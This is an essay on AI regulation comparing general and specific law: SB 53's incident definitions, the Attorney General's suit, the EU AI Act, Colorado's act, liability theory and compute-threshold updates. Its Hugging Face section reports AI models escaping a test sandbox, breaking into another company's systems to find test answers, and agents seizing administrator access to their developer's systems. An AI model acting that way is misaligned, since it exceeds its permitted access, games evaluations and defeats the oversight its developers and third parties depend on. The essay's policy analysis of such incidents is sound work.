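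Dickinson sees a recurring pattern, which he traces through printing, magazines and elevators, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate against it. In the 2023–24 Congress alone, members proposed more than 150 bills on AI. He expects such statutes to turn out badly for several reasons. Legislators can't collect the scattered and quickly changing information that a good rule about AI would need, so they write rules before anyone is sure which questions the rules should answer. The largest technology companies have far more at stake than any individual voter and work harder to influence the text, much as Litman says of copyright bills. And amending a regulation takes American agencies so much procedure that they often leave it alone, which lawyers call *ossification*. Dickinson doesn't oppose all new legislation, but he thinks it should be "rare, modest, and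 general".

Negligence law has a good record with new devices. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings, and few tug owners supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owner responsible without needing a legislature to write a rule about radios. It reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device.

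Copyright's record supports Dickinson's argument less clearly. Courts were able to apply fair use to search engines, while the definitions in the digital recording act did not cover the Rio, an MP3 player released six years after the act passed. But fair use is one exception in a long and detailed statute. When judges decided that piano rolls were not "copies," composers went unpaid for them until Congress created a new right.

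### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, one of the models was stronger than anything OpenAI had released. The models got out of their isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

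Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models had reached five customer datasets, but nobody reported an injury.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require a report of this incident. Accounts of the reason differ. KQED said the law covers only certain kinds of incident and expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) likewise reported the state's position that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, whose comments IT之家 published, blamed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

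Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an incident qualifies only if it involves a model above the compute threshold and is one of four kinds.

| Kind of incident | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, such as an uncontrolled cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | Far too small |
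| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour | Arguable |

The first three kinds did not cover the incident, however much compute OpenAI had used. KQED describes the exclusion for evaluations too broadly. The exclusion appears only in the fourth kind and covers only tests meant to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. She would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes.

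OpenAI has not disclosed whether the models passed the compute threshold. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) named OpenAI in January as the only publicly known "large frontier developer" under the law, so at least one of its models was above the threshold. But the duty to report depends on the model involved in the incident, and the law only encourages reports for models below the threshold. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

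Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 might have met the first condition, but it would not have produced a report, because the incident would still have been too mild for the first three kinds and doubtful under the fourth. The wording that caused this is technology-neutral. It refers to deaths, injuries, dollars and loss of control, so it would suit a model trained by any method. It missed the July hack because most of it requires serious harm, and the hack was a warning.

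SB 53 also imposes duties that do not depend on an injury. If the models were above the threshold, OpenAI had to manage the catastrophic risk from using them internally, follow its own published safety framework, and avoid materially misleading statements about either. A company that breaks these duties can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

### Amendments after the hack

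On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Its proposed wording would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

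The words "could bypass" would fix the main fault, because the definition would no longer require someone to be hurt first. But the definition closely follows what happened to Hugging Face, so it would not cover an agent that took over its own developer's computers without involving a third party. California later alleged that OpenAI's agents had done this by obtaining administrator access to critical company systems. The cybersecurity rules that OpenAI separately requested might reduce such takeovers, but monitoring for third-party incidents would not reveal them.

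The request also gives some evidence for Dickinson's point about influence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". He also interviewed Darren Kimura, an executive who thought large companies could absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. That is a reason to examine who bears the costs of a rule, though a rule can favour OpenAI and still be good.

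State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was saying that the governor should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, including cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might have covered the July incident, though it had the same compute threshold as SB 53.

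### Suing under old law

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that do not mention AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of *public nuisance*, which has been in California's Civil Code since 1872, covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

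The claims fit the facts fairly well. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring, but ran models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. He says the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the July attack that agents had already got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also lists intrusions into other companies' databases and into foreign government databases that hold health information.

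Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. Hand's ruling on the tugs suggests that the fact that a whole industry shares a problem may be a poor excuse. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI under general law over harm that they say ChatGPT did to children and other users.

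Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices, end the nuisance, repay money and give up profits. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The law doesn't specify how to count such violations. If a judge counted 80 incidents against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If she counted each misleading message to a customer, it could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading messages about pelvic implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

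The nuisance claim is less certain. Its closest Californian precedent is a lead paint suit that local governments began in 2000. An appeals court held in 2017 that the manufacturers were liable because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta repeatedly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But the paint was already in homes, whereas most of the danger he describes lies in future incidents. He will have to persuade a judge that this danger is already a nuisance.

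Criminal law offers less help. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act's central offences require somebody to access a computer intentionally. OpenAI had told its models to hack within a test, but had not told them to attack another company. Prosecutors cannot charge software, and they would struggle to find a person with the required intent.

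The suit shows that general law can reach conduct a specific statute missed, but enforcement depends on someone finding out about that conduct. Neither law that Bonta used requires a company to report an escaped model. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and acknowledged more than 80 to the state's investigators. More than 50 incidents were therefore unknown to the public until the state began asking, which it did because Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to publish the July incident.

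### Europe's list of techniques

A legislature can also write a new statute in general terms, and hope to combine the durability of old law with duties designed for AI. The European Commission partly tried this in April 2021. Its proposed AI Act defined AI as software that somebody had developed with a technique on an attached list and that pursued objectives set by humans. The list had three entries:

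- machine learning
- logic-based and knowledge-based approaches
- statistical approaches, including search and optimisation methods

The Commission could add techniques to the list without a new law. Critics complained mainly that the list was too broad, since its third entry seemed to cover ordinary statistical methods that companies had used for decades.

The final Act of 2024 has no list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It also drops the reference to objectives set by humans and allows objectives to be "explicit or implicit". California's SB 53 uses much the same words. The new definition is likely to last longer, but it is less clear about borderline cases, and in February 2025 the Commission had to issue guidelines on which simple programs fall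 outside it.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the list already covered it, because the first entry was machine learning. The gap was in a part of the proposal that named no technology. The Commission had assigned duties according to a system's *intended purpose*, with the heaviest for uses such as choosing job applicants or judging who should get credit. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and its developer may not know what customers will build with it.

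National governments added some provisions on general-purpose AI in their version of December 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for the developers of large models in June 2023. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with the threshold of 10^25 operations. They could fix a technology-neutral scheme with a technology-specific rule only because the Act had not yet passed. If the Commission had moved two years faster, the EU would have had to amend a new law almost at once.

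### Colorado's reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI act borrowed its main duty from negligence law. It required the developers and users of certain systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by algorithms in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A company that took listed steps, such as assessing a system's effects each year, was presumed to have taken reasonable care.

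Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but told legislators he had reservations and urged them to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before any judge had to decide what reasonable care meant, they replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies on notices to consumers, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a chance of human review.

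The phrase "reasonable care" works in negligence law because judges have spent many years defining it in accident cases. When Colorado adopted it for AI, no decisions had applied it to algorithms, so companies would have had to guess what it required while paying for the steps the law listed. Fair use was easier to apply when Congress enacted it in 1976 because judges had already developed it. Dickinson could fairly reply that laws against discrimination already applied to employers and lenders who used algorithms, and that Colorado would have lost little by relying on them. Colorado's experience is therefore stronger evidence against new general standards than against old ones.

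### Shavell's comparison

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when lawsuits are enough. Liability makes people pay after harm has happened, while regulation sets requirements beforehand. He compared them on four points:

1. **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, liability is better, because it leaves the company to choose the precautions.
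2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed everything a company owns, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
3. **Chance of a suit.** If victims are scattered, or can't tell who injured them, the company may never pay.
4. **Administrative cost.** The legal system bears the cost of liability mostly when harm occurs, while a regulator's costs continue every year.

Shavell thought the first and last points generally favoured liability, and the other two favoured regulation. Dickinson's argument about what legislators can't know is close to the first point, and it applies strongly to AI because developers understand their own models far better than any legislature does. SB 53 partly reflects this by letting each company write its own safety framework.

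The second and third points reinforce each other. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. It prevents an average of $100 million of harm a year, so it is worth taking. But suppose the developer has only $20 billion. If the law made it pay for every harm, however careful it had been, the precaution would save it an average of only $20 million a year (0.1 percent of $20 billion), so the developer would do better financially to skip the precaution.

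Negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to act, because a careful company owes nothing. Skipping the $50 million precaution would mean a 1 percent chance of losing $20 billion, an average loss of $200 million, so the developer would take the precaution. But this incentive depends on victims being able to prove what the developer failed to do. If they would succeed less than a quarter of the time, the average loss falls below $50 million and the developer is better off taking the risk. Victims' access to evidence can therefore matter as much as the company's wealth.

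Shavell concluded that the law should often use both regulation and liability, and that meeting a regulation should not automatically excuse a company from liability. A regulator's minimum standard can constrain developers who don't expect to pay damages, while liability gives those above the minimum a reason to do more.

### Where the copyright comparison weakens

Fair use worked well partly because courts are well suited to copyright disputes. Disputes over dangerous AI are different, and some of the differences are reasons to doubt that general standards can govern frontier AI on their own.

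Courts are slow. The longest copyright cases took seven to ten and a half years, and few people would still be using a particular AI model by the time a case that long ended. Dickinson's side has a partial reply. A ruling on a practice, such as testing a hacking model without adequate monitoring, can still apply after the model is no longer used, and a judge can issue a temporary order within weeks. But an order requires a plaintiff who knows about the danger, and the nuisance case over lead paint took 19 years.

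Damages also compensate for copyright losses much better than for disasters. In 1973 and 1984, judges declined to act on predicted harm to publishers and film studios. If they were wrong, Congress could still create a royalty, and the owners would have lost some money in the meantime. Waiting for proof of harm is a bad way to handle a model that might help somebody release a pathogen. Public nuisance law lets a judge act before the worst happens, and Bonta's suit may show how much evidence of risk a judge needs to do so.

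Evidence was also easier to get in the copyright cases. Sony and the studios could both survey Betamax owners, and anyone could buy a Rio and see what it did. Only OpenAI has full records of what its agents did in testing. Bonta alleges in his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Subpoena power did produce the figure of more than 80 incidents, but the state didn't begin investigating until September, about two months after the hack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes 15 states asking the company to explain itself, which they would hardly have needed to do if each had received a report.

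Finally, a standard becomes predictable only when judges decide cases under it, and few cases about dangerous models exist. Copyright owners have brought dozens of suits against AI companies because each can claim money for a work she owns. A near miss with a dangerous model usually leaves nobody with a loss worth suing over, and companies may settle the suits that do arise. Kaplow's analysis favours a rule when the same question arises often. Only a handful of companies train the strongest models, but one company had to ask more than 80 times whether it should tell anyone about an escaped agent. For that question, a short rule with a deadline would be easy to write and follow.

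Such a rule would also help general law work. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law is meant to produce the evidence that later decisions need. Dickinson fears that such laws will displace older principles, but drafters can prevent this in the text. SB 53 states that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies, which left Bonta free to sue under an 1872 statute.

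The amount of evidence SB 53 produces depends on how it defines its four kinds of incident. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Unless the legislature changes the definition, a developer can lose control of its agents dozens of times without any of those cases appearing in the summary.

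## How can a specific rule be kept up to date?

California's legislators could widen SB 53's list of incidents by passing another statute, but legislatures often don't make such repairs. Congress took 67 years to change the two-cent royalty on songs. A drafter who expects a rule to go out of date can include an *update mechanism*, a procedure for changing its numbers or definitions without a new statute. Copyright law has two that people have used for decades, one for prices and one for permissions.

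### Setting the price of a song

The tribunal that Congress created in the 1976 act raised the royalty from 2.75 cents to 4 cents in 1981. Later increases, some negotiated between music publishers and record companies, brought it to 9.1 cents in 2006. Consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1978, so a royalty that kept pace with them would have been about 8.5 cents.

Since a 2004 reform, three Copyright Royalty Judges have set the rates for five years at a time. Regular review does not guarantee a sensible rate. The judges left the royalty at 9.1 cents in 2008, and the largest publishers and record companies then twice agreed to keep it there. When they proposed the same rate again for 2023 to 2027, independent songwriters objected that the biggest publishers and the biggest record companies had the same owners. By then prices had risen about 45 percent since 2006. The judges rejected the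 deal in 2022, and a new settlement raised the royalty to 12 cents, with yearly adjustments for inflation.

Reviews can also leave companies unsure what they owe. An appeals court sent the streaming royalty rates for 2018 to 2022 back to the judges, and the rates became final only in 2023, after the period had ended. Companies that dislike a new rate can also turn to Congress. In 2002 small internet radio stations said that new royalties would ruin them, and within months Congress let them negotiate cheaper ones based on revenue. It allowed similar renegotiations in 2008 and 2009.

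The tribunal that set the rates could change only what Congress had authorized. When federal regulators abolished their limits on distant television stations, the tribunal added a charge for the extra stations that cable systems could now carry, but it had no power to remove the abolished limits from the formula.

### Permission to break a lock

The 1998 act that dealt with video recorders also forbids bypassing the locks, such as DVD encryption, that control access to copyrighted works, even for a lawful purpose. Some members of Congress feared that this would make fair use worthless in practice, so they added a review every three years. In each review, the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, exempts types of works where the ban is hurting lawful users or is likely to. Each exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

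The Librarian has completed nine rounds. The first, in 2000, produced two exemptions, one for research on the lists of websites that filtering software blocks and one for works whose locks had broken or become obsolete. Later rounds let film teachers copy clips from DVDs and let owners repair cars that run on locked software, as well as tractors, which few drafters in 1998 would have thought to mention.

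Critics mostly object that the people who want an exemption have to do the work. Until 2018, when the Copyright Office introduced a short renewal procedure, supporters had to prove the need for an exemption from scratch in every round, even if nobody opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, decided in 2005 that the process was failing consumers and sat out the next round. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress let the exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones lapse, so customers who unlocked a new phone to switch networks risked breaking federal law. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to reverse the decision, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014.

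The exemptions also cover only the person who breaks the lock. Selling a tool for the job usually remains illegal, and the Librarian can't change that, so a farmer may be allowed to fix the software in his tractor but unable to buy the program he needs. In 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for researchers who wanted to get past the controls on generative AI systems to study bias. The Copyright Office had advised that the main obstacle to the research was companies' control of their own services, rather than the ban.

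### Who can change an AI threshold

| Rule | Who decides | What prompts a change | How long it takes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US song royalties | Copyright Royalty Judges | Review every five years | About two years, longer with appeals | A new decision or settlement each time |
| Exemptions for breaking locks | Librarian of Congress | Review every three years | About a year | Nine rounds |
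| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Its own judgment | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Still 10^25 in 2026 |
| EU designation of one model | European Commission | Its own judgment or an expert panel's alert | No fixed period | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | A state agency, with a board's approval | Yearly review from 2027 | Ordinary state rulemaking | Vetoed in 2024 |
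| California's SB 53 | The legislature, on a department's advice | Yearly report | Usually until the following January | First report due 1 January 2027 |

A deadline forces officials to decide something. Without one, they can wait until somebody complains, which tends to favour changes in one direction. The US government kept raising its limits on computer exports because manufacturers lost sales whenever the limits were too low. An AI threshold that is too high puts the general public at risk, and the public rarely lobbies about it. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is an exception to this pattern.

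The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold by a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators to avoid relying on compute alone. It must act "when necessary", but the AI Act sets no date.

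Designation is a better tool for surprises, such as a strong model distilled cheaply, because the Commission can act on that model alone. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months. But each decision requires evidence, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to demand access to models. The panel of scientists that can send the Commission alerts now has a chair and vice-chair. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

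European legislators made a bigger change in 2026 by amending the Act itself. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the Act will take full effect in 2028, about a year later than planned. Companies had pressed for the delay.

### California's missing regulator

SB 1047 would have put a regulator in charge of the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described a new division of state government that would issue regulations every year from 2027, setting compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models. Its five-member board would have included people from the AI industry, academia and the open-source community. The final bill gave this job to a state agency instead. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted, according to *Legal Considerations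 for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on the website of the research institute LawAI.

The agency's power to update the computing threshold would have been limited, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and only the legislature could change that figure. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $150 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 would cost $45 million, so it would stay exempt even if the agency lowered the threshold to 10^25. If the price of computing then halved, a developer could use 1.3 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The agency could have exempted more models by raising the threshold, but lowering it would have added very few.

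Early drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine which developers the bill covered, so that it could keep up with new technology. By September 2025 legislators had removed that power to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They had also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the technology industry's lobbying had weakened the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 was meant to put into practice, had advised lawmakers to provide ways to change thresholds and replace the measures they are based on.

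Each year, the California Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations on SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers a model, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can check it. All three criteria favour defining models by training compute rather than by tests of ability. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A draft US House bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so a federal law could make California's threshold harder to change.

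The department's mandate covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused most of the trouble in July. The department also stopped taking public comments on 1 June, before the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute.

Most California statutes take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent. A law based on a recommendation in the first report would therefore normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. By then, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations at the time of the signing using about 8 × 10^24 operations at the threefold rate of improvement, or under 2 × 10^24 at the sixfold rate.

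In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that go beyond definitions. Under them, the state could order an emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, and it would write the baseline safety standards itself. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will make these decisions.

New York and Illinois copied California's threshold, and Maldonado reports that New York dropped its own cost floor and its coverage of distilled models in March 2026 to match it. Matching laws are easier for companies to follow, but each legislature now has to amend its own law to update the threshold. New York is at least building an office that could help it keep its law up to date. In September, Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) that the state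 might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Large developers must register by 1 January, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new team to enforce the law.

### Limits on handing over the job

Congress has usually let agencies interpret technical definitions, as Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) notes, and a federal AI law could do the same. Maldonado wants Congress to give this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. The Center would write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

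Agencies can be slow as well. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them, which can take several months to several years. Congress can shorten this process, or an agency can skip steps for good cause, as the export office did in October 2023 when it waived a 30-day wait for new chip controls. Biden's 2023 order required the Commerce Department to replace the 10^26 threshold with its own conditions and keep them current. The department had proposed a reporting rule but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order 15 months later.

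Courts can also overturn what an agency decides. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that the limit should be 1 horsepower. A court upheld the definition because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a judge would now decide which reading is better. Under another doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to settle questions of great economic importance.

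A statute that plainly tells an agency to define "frontier model" avoids most of this trouble. But if it mentions only compute, the agency may have no power to switch to a better measure. Opponents of delegation also fairly object that a very broad grant would let unelected officials decide which companies to regulate. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to tighten the constitutional test for such grants, which requires Congress to give an agency some guiding principle. California's agencies work under state law, so the federal doctrines would not have stopped the Attorney General from updating SB 53.

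### Counting the company instead of the model

A law can also cover any company above a revenue or spending threshold and apply to all its models, including those trained with little compute. Accountants already calculate revenue and spending, and a better training method doesn't make either threshold easier to avoid. SB 53 takes this approach only in part, because its $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

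The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, goes further. Its tests of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion raised for AI, $500 million a year in AI research spending, 500 employees working on AI, and 10^26 operations, a figure that a new seven-member commission could adjust. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on policy and budgets, a company would also have to control AI systems above a capability threshold that the commission would define.

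Several tests are better than one because companies grow in different ways. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that one of OpenAI's founders set up in 2024, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion the next year without selling a product. A valuation test would cover it, but a revenue test would not. None of the tests would cover a small group that fine-tunes an open model into something dangerous. Fixed dollar thresholds also lose value over time, as the two-cent royalty did, and a company near a threshold could split itself up to stay below it. SB 53 guards against such splitting by counting the revenue of affiliates.

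### Lines that move without a decision

The exemption for home radio equipment shifted in scope as people bought stereos, and the export rule tied to the best open model did so as people published models. Drafters can also make a compute threshold fall automatically by tying it to the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability.

The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 tied its coverage to a fixed level of capability. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If the computation needed to reach that level fell threefold a year, the threshold would have dropped to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by 2026 without a new vote or regulation. But nobody released a 10^26 model in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their plans with a model that did not exist. Legislators removed the capability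 clause when they added the cost floor.

Legislators could instead write a yearly fall in the threshold into the law, much as the song royalty now follows inflation. Governments publish a price index, but nobody publishes an accepted index of training efficiency. After three years, a threshold falling at the threefold yearly rate would be eight times as high as one falling at the sixfold rate.

Under American chemical law, the set of chemicals that need clearance changes as officials learn more. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals already in commerce, and a company must clear any new one with the agency first. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that AI models could similarly leave the frontier category once regulators understood them. Someone would still have to decide what counts as understanding a model, and every new version could be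 unfamiliar.

### Expiry dates

When Congress gave satellite television companies their own compulsory licence in 1988, it made the licence expire after six years, unlike the cable licence of 1976, which has no expiry date. Congress renewed the satellite licence five times by 2014, and used the 1999 renewal to let satellite companies carry local stations to viewers in their own areas. In 2019 it made a narrower version permanent. Congress made some of its few repairs to cable's outdated formula in the bill that renewed the satellite licence in 2010.

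An expiry date forces a decision but favours those who want the law to end. Satellite companies worked to renew their licence, but safety duties usually have fewer determined defenders. In July 2023 the federal programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists lapsed because Congress did not renew it in time, and inspectors lost their authority to enforce its rules.

Legislators can avoid that risk by having the threshold expire while the duty stays in force. Under SB 1047, the old threshold would have stayed in place if the agency had done nothing. A statute could instead cut the threshold tenfold on a set date unless officials had reviewed it by then. The companies that the lower threshold would newly cover would then have a reason to press for the review. Developers would need advance notice because training can take months, and the law could apply the lower threshold only to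 training that began after the date.
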